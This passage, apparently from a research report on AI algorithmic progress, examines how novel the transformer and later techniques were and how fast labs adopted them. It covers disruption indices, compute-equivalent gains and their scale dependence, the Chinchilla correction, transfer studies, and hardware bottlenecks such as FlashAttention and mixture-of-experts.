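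A weakness that matters more here is that the original index is no better than guessing at picking out honored papers. Zhou, Zhang and Bi (2026), in *Towards a framework for evaluating scientific disruption indices*, tested eight versions of the index on 10.7 million papers. They measured how often a paper linked to a major prize or similar honor outscored a randomly chosen other paper, where guessing would give 50%. The original index averaged 47% across five kinds of honor. Plain citation counts averaged 95%, but they can't measure novelty in a study of lags, because people cite a technique more once leading models use it.

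Ustyuzhanin, Trofimova and Zuenko (2026), in *Citations Are Late*, computed the index for the papers behind the change from older language networks to transformers. The 2014 paper that introduced attention scored +0.10, and BERT, an influential transformer from 2018, scored −0.06. They could not score the transformer paper because its record in the OpenAlex database is fragmented. Even with a clean record, nobody could have calculated its five-year score before mid-2022.

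The 2014 paper scores low because the transformer paper cites both it and the LSTM, a 1990s design that the 2014 paper also cites. The most important work to build on attention therefore counts under B and lowers attention's score. Fang and Evans (2025), in *Generalization and the Rise of System-level Creativity in Science*, try to fix this by checking whether later authors cite a paper together with work that extends it, which would mark it as a foundation. Their foundation index identified Nobel-winning papers better than the disruption index did. It's also closer to the definition of a conceptual insight as something further techniques build on. But it still depends on what happens after publication, so it can't be independent of adoption.

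### What the transformer paper added

The remaining method is to read the paper and compare it with earlier work. Before 2017, most leading translation systems were recurrent networks, which process a sentence one word at a time and update a running summary. Early versions encoded the whole sentence as one list of numbers, which worked badly for long sentences. In 2014, Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio added attention, which let the network use every word of the original when producing each word of the translation. *Effective Approaches to Attention-based Neural Machine Translation* (Luong, Pham and Manning, 2015) then tested simpler forms, including one that used only some of the words at a time.

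Self-attention, in which the words of one passage attend to each other, followed in 2016. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output and make deep networks easier to train, came from image recognition. Vaswani and colleagues cite all of this work, as well as layer normalization, and their own formula for attention is close to an existing one:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

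In scaled dot-product attention, each word has three lists of numbers, called its query, key and value. The network multiplies a word's query by every word's key, entry by entry, and adds up the products to get a score for each pair. It divides each score by √d, where d is the length of a key. The softmax function turns the results into weights that sum to one, and the output is the weighted average of the values. Only the division by √d was new. Without it, long keys tend to give large scores, nearly all the weight goes to one word, and training slows down.

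The paper also introduced multi-head attention, which runs several attention heads in parallel. Using a single head lowered the score on BLEU, a measure of translation quality, by 0.9 points. For comparison, the full-size transformer scored 28.4 on English-to-German translation. The paper's main contribution, though, was removing recurrence and relying on attention alone to move information between words, which lets a chip process all the words of a training passage at once.

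### One large step or many small ones

The case for seeing the transformer as many small steps starts with the earlier techniques it built on. NIPS (2017), which accepted the transformer paper, has published three reviewers' reports. One reviewer wrote that none of the underlying techniques were "strikingly novel in themselves", though combining them was a major achievement. Recurrence was also no longer the only approach to machine translation. According to *Context in Neural Machine Translation* (2019), a translation model that used convolutions, which combine neighboring words, came out in May 2017, one month before the transformer outperformed it.

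In *The Best of Both Worlds*, Chen, Firat and colleagues (2018) observed that each new design came with modeling and training techniques that could also work with other designs. They applied several of these techniques to a recurrent network, and it beat the transformer on both of the standard translation tests they used. Much of the transformer's lead in translation quality therefore came from the techniques introduced with it rather than its core design.

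But a second NIPS reviewer called the same paper "an entirely novel architecture", and Vaswani and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, no earlier model of its kind had relied entirely on self-attention. Ustyuzhanin and colleagues found that the share of recurrent models in language-processing papers fell from 43% in 2016 to 7% in 2022, while the transformer's share rose from zero to 47%. This shift continued despite the improved recurrent network of 2018, which suggests that the translation score was never the transformer's main advantage.

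One side is mostly judging the transformer's parts, which were old or slightly modified, and the other is mostly judging their arrangement, which was new. In Henderson and Clark's terms, the transformer is at least an architectural innovation, and it is a radical one if removing recurrence counts as overturning a core concept. Either way, it isn't an increment. This verdict doesn't depend on the later decline of recurrent models, which shouldn't count in judging novelty.

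### How quickly developers adopted it

The transformer's lag is 12 months if it ends at OpenAI's first GPT model and 16 months if it ends at Google's BERT, released in October 2018. Both were leading language models of their day. OpenAI reported that GPT beat the previous best results on nine of twelve tasks, and Google reported new records for BERT on eleven. OpenAI had not invented the transformer, so an in-house head start can't explain the shorter lag.

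Standard use came soon afterward, though it is harder to date. In early 2018 the best-known new language models, such as ELMo and ULMFiT, were still recurrent. By mid-2019 nearly all of the prominent new ones were transformers, including GPT-2, XLNet and RoBERTa. Transformers therefore became standard somewhere between 16 and 24 months after publication.

The transformer is therefore a good candidate for an insight that developers adopted quickly. It took 12 months to reach first use, slightly less than the 14-month median for the five smaller components in the last section.

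### How the choice of unit changes the answer

All of this treats the transformer as one technique, but GPT and BERT each used only part of it. The original has an encoder, which reads the source sentence, and a decoder, which writes the translation. GPT kept the decoder and BERT kept the encoder. One could reasonably count attention, normalization and the other parts as separate techniques, which would make the dates quite different.

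| What counts as the technique | First published | Months to GPT |
|---|---|---|
| Attention in translation | September 2014 | 45 |
| Residual connections | December 2015 | 30 |
| Self-attention | January 2016 | 29 |
| Layer normalization | July 2016 | 23 |
| Multi-head attention | June 2017 | 12 |
| The whole transformer | June 2017 | 12 |

Some of these lags do not measure the time to a technique's first use. Google's 2016 translation system, for example, already used attention and residual connections. But the table still shows how much the result depends on where the cuts are made.

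Three researchers could describe the transformer's history accurately and still reach different conclusions about whether insights are slow and increments are fast. One could count the transformer as a single insight with a lag of 12 months, which is evidence against the claim that insights are slow. Another could count its five parts as increments with a median lag of 29 months, which is evidence against the claim that increments are fast. A third could call the 2014 attention mechanism the insight and multi-head attention a refinement of it. The lags would then be 45 months for the insight and 12 months for the increment, which fits both claims.

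Conversely, anyone who groups RMSNorm, SwiGLU, rotary embedding and grouped-query attention as "the modern transformer" can present four modest changes as one new design. Henderson and Clark avoid this problem by using a whole product that a company sells to an end user as their unit of analysis. Language models have no natural boundary below the level of the whole model, so researchers have to set one before they look at any dates.

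### A coding rule for novelty

One way to keep later events out of the judgment is to rate papers from their text alone. *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) used a language model to score 36,113 papers from a major machine learning conference from 0 to 10 for their potential to disrupt, based on their titles and abstracts. But the training data of a model from the 2020s includes a great deal about which ideas succeeded, and human experts have the same problem. Ustyuzhanin and colleagues also used language models to read abstracts, and instructed the models to use no outside knowledge and to quote the words that supported each judgment, which limits hindsight but cannot remove it.

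The following rule borrows that safeguard and needs no citation counts:

1. *Texts.* Someone who does no coding collects the first public description of each technique and the earlier works it builds on, and deletes any remark about popularity or later use. Coders see nothing else.
2. *Unit.* Each description gets one entry, for the change that it presents as its main contribution. Parts that it borrows belong to earlier entries.
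3. *Baseline.* Coders compare the technique with the established method that the description sets out to improve or replace.
4. *Parts list.* All entries use the same list of parts: how information moves between words, how the network processes each word, normalization, word order, routing to experts, the main training task, the training procedure, data, number formats, and the division of work among chips.
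5. *Question A.* Does the technique replace the working principle of a part on the list?
6. *Question B.* Does it add or remove a part, or change how the parts connect?
7. *Question C.* Had an earlier work already made the same change for the same kind of task?
8. *Code.* Novelty is low if A and B are both "no". If either is "yes", novelty is high when C is "no" and medium when C is "yes".
9. *Evidence.* Coders copy out a sentence to support each answer. Two people code every entry separately, so that the study can report how often they agree.

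Applied to five techniques, the rule gives these results:

| Technique | A: new principle | B: new parts or links | C: earlier precedent | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | yes | yes | no | high |
| Multi-token prediction | yes | no | yes (2020) | medium |
| SwiGLU | yes | no | yes (2016) | medium |
| RMSNorm | no | no | not needed | low |
| Auxiliary-loss-free load balancing | no | no | not needed | low |

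These codes only illustrate the rule, because anyone who has seen the lags can no longer code the techniques blind. High novelty is only part of the definition of a conceptual insight.

Two of the answers are open to dispute. Vaswani and colleagues cite a 2016 model that already used attention without recurrence, but to judge how two sentences relate rather than to produce a new sentence. A coder who considers those the same kind of task would lower the transformer's novelty rating to medium. The rating of the load-balancing method depends on the parts list. The method replaces a penalty with a direct adjustment of the routing scores, so if the list counted balancing as a separate part, the answer to A would be "yes" and the method could be rated highly novel. The list includes routing but not balancing, and routing works as before. Whoever runs the study must therefore fix the list before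 coding starts and not add parts later to suit a particular technique.

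## Judging how large and how general the gains were

How new a technique is doesn't determine how much it helps. A change with no new idea in it can save a lab most of its training budget, while an original design can perform worse than the standard one. Researchers usually express the benefit of a training technique as a *compute-equivalent gain*, which is the old method's training compute divided by the new method's at equal performance. If the old method needs 6 × 10^15 FLOP to reach a certain error and the new one needs 2 × 10^15, the gain is 3.

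### Why a gain can grow with compute

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) treats the gain from a technique as a function of training compute, f(C), so it can differ between small and large models. A model trained the old way with compute C performs as well as one trained the new way with C/f(C). People often quote a single gain per technique, as if it were the same for models of every size.

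Performance here means loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. Loss tends to fall with compute along a curve of this form:

L = E + A × C^(−α)

E is the loss that remains however good the model is, because text is partly unpredictable. A sets the height of the curve and α sets how fast it falls. Equating the old method's loss with the new method's gives the gain:

f(C) = (A_old / A_new)^(1/α_new) × C^(1 − α_old/α_new)

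If both methods have the same α, the last factor is 1 and the gain is constant. If the new method has a larger α, the gain rises with compute, which makes it a *scale-dependent gain*.

Gundlach and colleagues fitted A = 39.7 and α = 0.067 for the LSTM, the older recurrent design, and A = 86.2 and α = 0.093 for a modern transformer. The exponent on C is then 1 − 0.067/0.093, or about 0.28. For an LSTM trained with 10^16 FLOP, the formula gives a gain of about 7 from switching to the transformer. The gain rises to 14 at 10^17 FLOP and 26 at 10^18, although neither design changes.

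### Small components and one large change

A 2024 study led by Anson Ho of Epoch AI estimated that language models needed 22,000 times less compute in 2023 than in 2012 to reach the same performance. To explain this estimate, Gundlach and colleagues began by changing one component at a time in a transformer with 3.6 million weights.

| Change | Gain |
|---|---|
| SwiGLU instead of an older activation function | 1.17× |
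| Rotary position embedding instead of the 2017 method | 1.44× |
| RMSNorm instead of layer normalization | 1.09× |
| Normalizing before each step of a layer instead of after it | 1.87× |
| AdamW, a method of adjusting the weights, instead of simple gradient descent | 1.67× |
| Newer schedules for the size of each adjustment | under 1.05× |

The combined effect of these changes is smaller than the product of their separate effects. Separate tests of four components predict that reverting them together, to imitate an early transformer, would undo a gain of 3.55×, but it undid only 1.33×. From the LSTM to the modern transformer, multiplying predicts a gain of 21.7×, but the measured gain was 7.9×. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that the parts of each design suit one another, so an old part does more damage in a new design than it did in its original setting. Multiplying the results of single-component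 tests therefore exaggerates the value of increments.

Next they trained transformers with about 1.6 to 29 million weights, and LSTMs of similar size, to see how the gap changed with compute. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew from 7.9× at about 10^15 FLOP to 29× at higher budgets. The early and modern transformers, by contrast, improved at nearly the same rate.

Extending the curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a leading budget in 2023, gives a total gain of about 3,360×. The move from the LSTM to an early transformer accounts for a factor of 352, a correction to the balance between model size and data, known as Chinchilla, for 3.7, and everything else for 2.6. Because these factors multiply, their shares add up only on a logarithmic scale, where the first two make up 88% of the total. At small scale, the researchers could account for less than 100×, even with generous allowances for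 better data and other changes they did not test.

If this is right, one conceptual insight improved efficiency far more than the increments that followed it. The insight would also have looked less impressive to people deciding whether to adopt it, because much of its benefit appeared only at scales nobody had reached yet.

### How far to trust the extrapolation

The LSTM runs stop at around 10^17 FLOP, so the 2023 figure is about five orders of magnitude above them. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Ho calls this "heroically extrapolating", but he also thinks the results are substantial evidence for scale dependence.

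Small errors in α have large effects over that distance. Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the two exponents by 25% either way. When they kept the curves fixed to the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP, the total ranged from 485× to 35,860×. Without that constraint, it ranged from 17× to 2.16 million×. Their first version put the total at 6,930×, about twice the current figure. The transformer and the Chinchilla correction accounted for most of the gain in every variant, so the ranking of the contributions is much more certain than the size of the total.

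Even the ranking depends on a fair test of the LSTM. Researchers have spent years finding good settings for transformers at scale and hardly any time on LSTMs, and better LSTM settings might narrow the gap. On the other hand, the experiments may understate the transformer's advantage, because they used passages of only 128 words and word fragments, and recurrent networks have most trouble with long passages. Gundlach and colleagues also cite a 2021 study of speech models by Droppo and Elibol, who found that transformers improved faster with scale than LSTMs did, so the result is less likely to come from one team's settings.

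The claim that the later components have a constant gain is weaker than it looks. The fitted α is 0.089 for the early transformer and 0.093 for the modern one. By the formula above, even that small difference would roughly double the later components' combined gain between 10^15 and 10^22 FLOP. Their gain would still be much smaller than the transformer's, but a coder should write "little sign of growth" rather than "none" beside SwiGLU or RMSNorm.

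### Why the rate of progress depends on the starting point

Scale dependence also complicates statements such as "algorithms improve threefold each year". Suppose a lab switches from LSTMs to transformers in 2018 and then increases only its compute. Someone who compares each year's model with an LSTM will find that the gain keeps rising and may report steady algorithmic progress, even though the lab improved its algorithm only once.

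Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this numerically with a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts models, the design DeepSeek-V3 uses. The gain over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, while the gain over ordinary transformers stays at 2×.

A study of adoption should compare each technique with the method developers would otherwise have used, at the compute level of leading models when the technique came out. A developer choosing a network design in 2018 could not use the gain it would give at 2023 budgets. If coders credit the transformer with its 2023 gain and a technique from 2023 with its gain on release, the transformer's gain includes the effect of years of scaling, which can make it look more important.

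### The Chinchilla correction

A developer with a fixed compute budget can train a larger model on less text or a smaller model on more. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published a rule that favored size. Under that rule, a developer with ten times the compute should train a model about 5.4 times as large on only 1.9 times as much text. In March 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind showed that model size and the amount of text should grow at similar rates. For the same increase in compute, their fitted loss formula implies a model about 2.8 times as large and 3.5 times as much text. They trained a model this way and named it Chinchilla.

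The formula for a model with N weights, trained on D words and word fragments, is:

L = 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28 + 1.69

The first term penalizes a small model and the second penalizes too little text. With 10^23 FLOP, the 2020 rule gives a model with about 220 billion weights, trained on 75 billion words and fragments. The first penalty is 0.06 and the second is 0.37, so most of the avoidable loss comes from too little text. The 2022 formula gives about 15 billion weights and 1.1 trillion words and fragments, which changes the penalties to 0.14 and 0.17. The total loss falls from 2.12 to about 2.0.

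Gundlach and colleagues combined the two rules into a formula for the gain, assuming that the 2022 result is correct. It gives these values:

| Training compute (FLOP) | Gain from the correction |
|---|---|
| 10^19 | 1.0× |
| 10^20 | 1.2× |
| 10^21 | 1.8× |
| 10^22 | 3.4× |
| 10^23 | 7.3× |
| 10^24 | 18× |

The table largely explains why the error lasted two years. Byrnes (2026) suggests in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that the mistake mattered little until training runs became very large, and that finding it required many large runs. Barnett puts the Chinchilla experiments at about 10^23 FLOP, roughly a third of the compute OpenAI had used to train GPT-3 in 2020.

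The first reason is only partly convincing, because GPT-3 was already large enough that a better balance would have saved a lot of compute. Labs also had little cause to doubt the rule, since it fitted the smaller models Kaplan's team had based it on. In 2024, Tomer Porian and colleagues reproduced the 2020 result and traced the error to three details. Kaplan's team had left out the compute used by the network's last layer, used a warm-up period that was too long for small models, and not tuned the training settings separately for each model size.

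None of this involved a new principle. The correction rates low under the coding rule for novelty because it adjusts a ratio, yet at the largest budgets it produced a larger gain than all the transformer components in the earlier table combined. Adoption lag also understates how long the correction took, because most of the delay came before there was a paper to adopt.

### Sorting techniques by their dependence on compute

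In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) distinguished compute-independent techniques, which help about equally at every scale, from compute-dependent ones, which help little, or do harm, until models become large. They estimated gains from the original papers, then tested some of the techniques on models with about 50 million and 110 million weights.

| Technique | Class | Estimate from papers | 50 million weights | 110 million weights |
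|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer normalization | independent | 1.67× | 1.84× | 1.42× |
| Rotary position embedding | independent | 1.7× | 1.87× | 1.35× |
| Both, plus FlashAttention | independent | not given | 3.48× | 1.80× |
| Multi-query attention | dependent | 1× | 0.67× | 0.93× |
| Sparse attention | dependent | 4.8–7× | 0.52× | 0.96× |

FlashAttention computes ordinary attention with fewer slow data transfers on the chip. In sparse attention, each word draws on only some of the earlier words.

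Sanderson and colleagues take these results as support for their two classes, and the bottom two rows move in the expected direction. But when the model roughly doubled in size, the gains of the supposedly compute-independent techniques shrank, and the combined gain nearly halved. Techniques that did not depend on compute would have kept their gains. Two model sizes are too few to show whether the decline continues, and every run stopped after 50,000 steps, while full training takes about 600,000.

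The last column also contains an inconsistency. In the larger model, sparse attention reached a lower loss than the unmodified network, 3.418 against 3.542. Under the study's definition, any technique that matches the baseline's loss within the same number of steps has a gain of at least 1, so if the losses are correct, the gain of 0.96 listed for sparse attention is wrong. The same problem affects multi-query attention. Correcting it would strengthen the case that these two techniques improve with scale.

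Sanderson and colleagues estimate a gain of 20–50× for the transformer, based on the compute figures in the 2017 paper. The upper end compares one transformer with an ensemble, a group of networks trained separately and then combined. This comparison inflates the gain because an ensemble uses much more compute to get a slightly better score.

### Why two teams disagree about mixture-of-experts

Sanderson and colleagues put the gain from mixture-of-experts at about 7×, and Gundlach and colleagues put it at 2× or less, but neither team tested the gain itself. The 7× comes from Google's Switch Transformer, which reached the same loss as an ordinary model about seven times faster while doing the same amount of computation per word. The ordinary model was fixed at about 200 million weights, and a model that small uses compute inefficiently when it trains for a long time, because its size eventually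 limits it. A developer could have closed part of the gap by using the same amount of compute to train a larger ordinary model.

Gundlach and colleagues relied mainly on studies that come closer to this fairer comparison. One found a gain of slightly under 2× for image models. In another, a mixture-of-experts model only approached the performance of ordinary models with twice the compute. At the scales those studies covered, 2× is the better estimate for a developer deciding how to spend a budget.

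Gundlach and colleagues assumed a constant 2× gain, which may be too low for the largest models. They now acknowledge that newer ways of scaling the number of experts might change this. *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025) reports training more than 300 models to find out how the gain depends on the design, then building one with 17.5 billion weights that achieved the predicted gain of over 7×. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (August 2026) cites this result and another estimate of 20×, and argues that the gain grows with compute. A coder should record a range of 2× to 7× and mark the technique as probably scale-dependent.

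### Whether gains carry over to other settings

A gain measured only once, by the people who invented the technique, may not hold in other settings. Gundlach and colleagues found that the original papers generally reported larger gains than later comparisons did.

*Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021), the best-known test of this, compared dozens of changes in a single codebase. Sharan Narang and colleagues, mostly at Google, started from a transformer with 223 million weights and kept either the number of weights or the amount of computation roughly constant. They pre-trained each version on web text, then trained it further on language understanding, summarization, and answering questions from memory. Separately, they trained each version to translate English into German.

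Most of the changes made no meaningful difference. Those that helped usually did so across all the tasks, and they fell into three groups:

- minor changes, such as SwiGLU and RMSNorm
- changes that added weights or made the model slower
- changes that researchers had first developed in the same codebase, including mixture-of-experts

The last group suggests that some gains depend on undocumented software details. Faulty reimplementations are a less likely explanation, since Narang and colleagues asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check the new versions, and all six who replied confirmed that they were correct.

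The study seems to show that increments generalize and ambitious designs do not, but its test favored increments to some degree. The researchers deliberately used the same training settings for every version, and those settings suited the standard transformer. A small change can do well with settings chosen for the original, whereas a very different design may need its own. The test is still informative about adoption, because a developer who tries an unfamiliar technique for a week is also likely to keep the existing settings.

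Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, repeated the exercise at Tencent with newer techniques and larger models. They tested 19 modifications in a network with 1.2 billion weights (their count of 20 includes the unmodified baseline) and scored each version on 12 sets of questions. They trained the baseline three times from different random starting points to estimate how much scores vary by chance. Six modifications scored better than the baseline by more than chance variation would suggest, six scored worse, and seven were indistinguishable from it.

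When a team tests 19 techniques, a few will look good by luck. After a strict correction for this, only two improvements remained. One was Softpick, which lets attention ignore some words completely. It raised average accuracy from 48.3% to 49.2%. The other was HybridNorm, but training with it broke down on all three attempts at 3 billion weights.

The ranking of the promising techniques also changed between the two sizes. One combination looked unremarkable at 1.2 billion weights and came first at 3 billion. Like the 2021 study, this one used a single set of training settings, so a technique that failed as a simple replacement might still work with different settings.

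Zhao and colleagues also found that a small increase in loss can accompany a large drop in accuracy. Replacing the softmax function in attention with a sigmoid, which scores each word independently, raised loss only 2.4% above the baseline but lowered accuracy by 16 percentage points. This mismatch appeared only with changes to how attention produces its output, so loss is still a usable measure of gains for most of the components discussed here.

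### Whether important ideas cost more to develop

Barnett's estimates are rough evidence against the possibility that deeper ideas are slow because their experiments need more compute. The experiments for latent attention, DeepSeek's method of compressing the data a model stores about earlier words, used about 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP. This was nearly 4,000 times as much as the experiments in the transformer paper used, although latent attention is the narrower idea.

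Most of that difference reflects when the two papers were published. Among techniques whose experiments used a significant amount of compute, the amount grew by a factor of 2.53 a year (95% confidence interval 1.86 to 3.38). The papers are nearly seven years apart, so growth at the central rate accounts for a factor of about 600, and growth at the top of the interval accounts for the whole difference.

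Comparing techniques from the same year is more useful:

| Technique | Date | Development compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | June 2017 | 4.0 × 10^19 |
| AdamW | November 2017 | 1.8 × 10^19 |
| Latent attention | May 2024 | 1.6 × 10^23 |
| Auxiliary-loss-free load balancing | August 2024 | 2.8 × 10^21 |
| Multi-token prediction | April 2024 | 3.9 × 10^23 |

Developing the transformer in 2017 took about twice as much compute as developing AdamW, a modest change to an existing training method. The three techniques from 2024 differed in compute by a factor of 140, though all of them were changes to an existing design. There is no sign in these few cases that conceptually deeper ideas take more compute to develop. Barnett also calculates that researchers could have developed about half of the 36 techniques under a cap equal to GPT-2's training compute.

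These figures cover only the experiments in the published papers. They omit failed attempts, earlier work and later trials at scale, and a scale-dependent idea may not need much compute until those later trials. Inventing the transformer took little compute, but nobody could have measured its full advantage with 4 × 10^19 FLOP. According to Forethought, growing compute makes such ideas easier to notice, since in 2026 even a badly built transformer would obviously beat an LSTM. A lab with a large budget may therefore recognize the next idea of this kind sooner.

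### What measures of efficiency miss

Byrnes, who studies AI safety and stresses that he has no experience of training language models, divides their algorithmic progress into five categories:

1. *The core learning method.* This covers the transformer and then, by his estimate, probably less than a further 10× from 2018 to early 2026.
2. *Techniques that allow long inputs.* He considers these very important but has no figure for them.
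3. *Optimizations for particular hardware and training setups.* This work never ends, because the hardware keeps changing, but each setup has a ceiling.
4. *Better data.* Examples are material written by experts and text generated by stronger models.
5. *Changes that efficiency does not really capture.* These include training on human feedback, long reasoning, the use of images and sound, and tools.

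Compute-equivalent gain suits the first category best. In the third, FlashAttention has a gain of 1× by definition, because it performs mathematically equivalent operations, yet it cut training time for Sanderson and colleagues' larger model from 484 minutes to 320. In the fourth, changing the data can change the loss scale, which makes comparisons difficult. Ho suspects that better data accounts for most recent progress in software. If so, a study limited to network designs and training methods leaves out most of that progress.

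The fifth category raises a more basic objection. A gain compares the compute that two methods need to reach the same performance, so it has no finite value if the old method would need infinite compute to get there, as Gundlach and colleagues note. One reader of Byrnes's post argued that reinforcement learning on checkable answers had made possible advanced mathematics and programming that were far out of reach for GPT-3 and GPT-4. The reader still wanted to count this training as an efficiency improvement, because it lets a smaller model match a larger one on benchmarks.

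Both views can be right about different tasks. Researchers can calculate an efficiency gain on tests where older models had some success, and Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate of about 10× for early reasoning models. Researchers can't calculate a gain on tasks where older models scored zero at every size, so a ranking by efficiency would leave out the techniques that look most like conceptual insights.

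Estimates of the overall speed of progress also depend on what is counted. Ho's 2024 study of pre-training found a gain of roughly 3× a year. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI risk, includes post-training and estimates 16× to 60× a year for models from 2023 to 2025. Neither rate shows whether the progress came from many increments or a few insights.

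### Recording gain and generality

A coder can handle most of these problems by making four entries for each technique. The first is the gain over the method it replaced, at the training budget of leading models when the technique appeared, with anything under 2× counted as small. The second is whether the gain changes with compute. The third is whether people other than the inventors found a benefit in a different setting. The fourth is whether the technique made possible something that the old method could not do at any tested scale. If it did, the coder describes the new ability and leaves the gain blank.

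Independent measurements should take priority over the inventors' own. For rotary embedding, Sanderson and colleagues derived 1.7× from the original paper, Gundlach and colleagues measured 1.44×, and EleutherAI reported 1.1× to 1.3×. The entry is "small" in each case, so the disagreement does no harm. Applied to six techniques, the first three entries look like this:

| Technique | Size of gain | Changes with compute | Benefit found elsewhere |
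|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | large | grows | yes |
| Chinchilla correction | large | grows | yes |
| Mixture-of-experts | 2× or more | probably grows | yes |
| SwiGLU | small | little sign | yes |
| RMSNorm | small | little sign | yes |
| Multi-token prediction | not established | grows | DeepSeek's own version |

Techniques that nobody adopted will have more blanks because few people measure them again. Treating a blank as a small gain would make them look worse than the evidence supports, so missing entries should stay missing in the comparison with adoption lags.

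## Judging what hardware and software it had to wait for

A technique can be original and useful but go unused for years because developers can't run it efficiently on the chips they own. One alternative to the depth explanation is that this integration difficulty accounts for most of the differences in adoption lag. Testing this requires recording what hardware and software each technique needed, without considering how new the idea was.

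### Lamb's rule

Petros Lamb gives the most specific version of this judgment in *What Actually Works* (2025), an essay on which network designs reached commercial models between 2023 and 2025. Lamb sorts techniques by the software that developers have to change.

| What has to change | Lamb's case | Time from paper to standard use |
|---|---|---|
| The model definition alone | Grouped-query attention | 12–18 months |
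| GPU kernels | FlashAttention | 24–30 months |
| Serving systems | Mixture-of-experts | 36–48 months |

To change only the model definition, developers edit the code that describes the network and wait for their next training run. A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation on a graphics chip (GPU), such as multiplying two matrices. A new kernel has to pass from research code into a library, then into a stable release of a framework such as PyTorch, and then into each company's systems. Serving means running a finished model for its users, and a new serving system requires finding another way to divide a model among many machines.

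Lamb calls the rule a heuristic. It rests on three cases, one per category, and on one author's reading of public documents. Almost any three techniques with different lags would fit a rule with three categories, so the ranges are closer to descriptions of these cases than to estimates. In a follow-up, *The Hardware Friction Map*, Lamb changes the range for kernels to 20–24 months and gives the range for serving systems no upper limit, only a lower one of 36 months.

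To Lamb's credit, the essay names results that would refute the rule. One is a technique that needs new kernels but takes less than a year to become standard. Another is a technique that needs new serving systems but catches on within one retraining cycle, which the follow-up puts at 12 to 18 months. Lamb also claims more broadly that techniques succeed when they suit GPUs. A technique that suits GPUs badly but becomes standard in frontier models would count against that claim.

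Slow adoption of easy changes is a problem for the rule that this list omits. RMSNorm and SwiGLU require only a new model definition, yet each took 26 months to reach its first leading model. Lamb allows 12 to 18 months for a change to become standard. Most of each 26-month wait came before 2023, when fewer companies trained large models, so it falls outside the period Lamb studied. But the work of integrating a few lines of code can hardly explain a two-year wait.

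### FlashAttention

Because attention scores every pair of words, a passage of N words gives a matrix of N × N scores. At 8,192 words, that is 67 million scores for each attention head in each layer. A GPU has a large, relatively slow main memory and a small, very fast memory on the chip itself. The score matrix is too big for the fast memory, so the usual procedure moved it back and forth:

1. Compute the scores and write them to the slow memory.
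2. Read them back, turn them into weights with the softmax function, and write the weights to the slow memory.
3. Read the weights back and use them to average the values.

The chip spent much of its time waiting for data. FlashAttention, which Tri Dao and colleagues published in May 2022, avoids the wait by tiling. It loads a block of queries, keys and values into the fast memory, computes that block's scores, adds their contribution to the output and discards them, so it never writes the full matrix of scores to the slow memory.

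Softmax divides each weight by a total over the whole row, which isn't available until the chip has processed every block. The kernel therefore keeps two running totals, one of the weighted values and one of the exponentials, and divides at the end. Suppose one word has four scores whose exponentials are 1, 3, 4 and 2, and the matching values are 10, 20, 30 and 40. The ordinary method gives (1×10 + 3×20 + 4×30 + 2×40) / (1 + 3 + 4 + 2) = 270/10 = 27. With blocks of two, the first block gives totals of 70 and 4. The second adds 200 and 6, which makes 270 and 10, so the answer is again 27. Real kernels also subtract the largest score so far, to keep the exponentials from overflowing, and rescale both totals whenever a larger score turns up. Both totals are scaled by the same factor, so it cancels in the division.

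FlashAttention computes the same sum as standard attention in a different order, so the result is identical apart from rounding. Lamb puts the speedup for attention at two to four times, with 10 to 20 times less memory for long passages. Because the output is almost exactly the same, a developer can add FlashAttention to a model that is already trained.

By Lamb's dates, an early package appeared about six months after the FlashAttention paper and worked on only one generation of GPUs. FlashAttention-2 followed in July 2023, and PyTorch 2.2 included it in January 2024. By May 2024, 24 months after the first paper, major new models used such kernels by default.

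FlashAttention reached standard libraries sooner than this suggests. PyTorch 2.0, released in March 2023, already contained its first version, ten months after the paper. Meta's LLaMA, released a month earlier, took part of its attention code from the same work, so the lag to first use was nine months at most. This doesn't meet Lamb's test for refutation, because a method can be in a library without being standard. But it shows that "two years for a kernel" describes the end of the process, and that the developers of at least one leading model didn't wait for PyTorch to include the method.

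Lamb's follow-up divides the 20-month delay into about eight months for getting the kernel into PyTorch, six for companies to check that it gave the same numbers at scale, and six for other software to catch up. These look like rough guesses, because eight months from May 2022 ends a year before the PyTorch release that Lamb treats as the breakthrough. None of the delay came from writing the kernel, which already existed when the paper came out.

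### Mixture-of-experts

In 1991, Robert Jacobs, Michael Jordan, Steven Nowlan and Geoffrey Hinton proposed training several small networks, or experts, and a gating network that sets how much each contributes to the output. Every expert processed every input, so the method saved no computation. In January 2017, Noam Shazeer and colleagues at Google placed thousands of experts between the layers of an LSTM and ran only a few for each word. This allowed a model to have more weights without more computation per word. Google's Switch Transformer of January 2021 applied the idea to transformers, sent each word to a single expert, and reached 1.6 trillion weights.

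In a current model, the experts replace the part of each layer that processes words separately. For every word, the layer does three things:

1. A small router gives each expert a score.
2. The router keeps the k experts with the highest scores.
3. Those experts process the word, and the layer adds up their outputs, weighted by score.

DeepSeek-V3 has 256 experts in each such layer. *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison* (Raschka, 2025) explains that the router picks eight and a ninth is always active, so the model uses 37 billion of its 671 billion weights for any one word.

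Routing tends to become lopsided because an expert that happens to receive more words learns faster, scores higher and receives more still. The Switch Transformer's penalty for uneven use was:

penalty = α × N × Σ fᵢPᵢ

N is the number of experts, fᵢ is the share of words that expert i receives, Pᵢ is the average probability the router gives it, and α sets the strength. With four experts used evenly, every fᵢ and Pᵢ is a quarter, so N times the sum of fᵢPᵢ is 1. If the router sends every word to one expert with probability 1, the result is 4.

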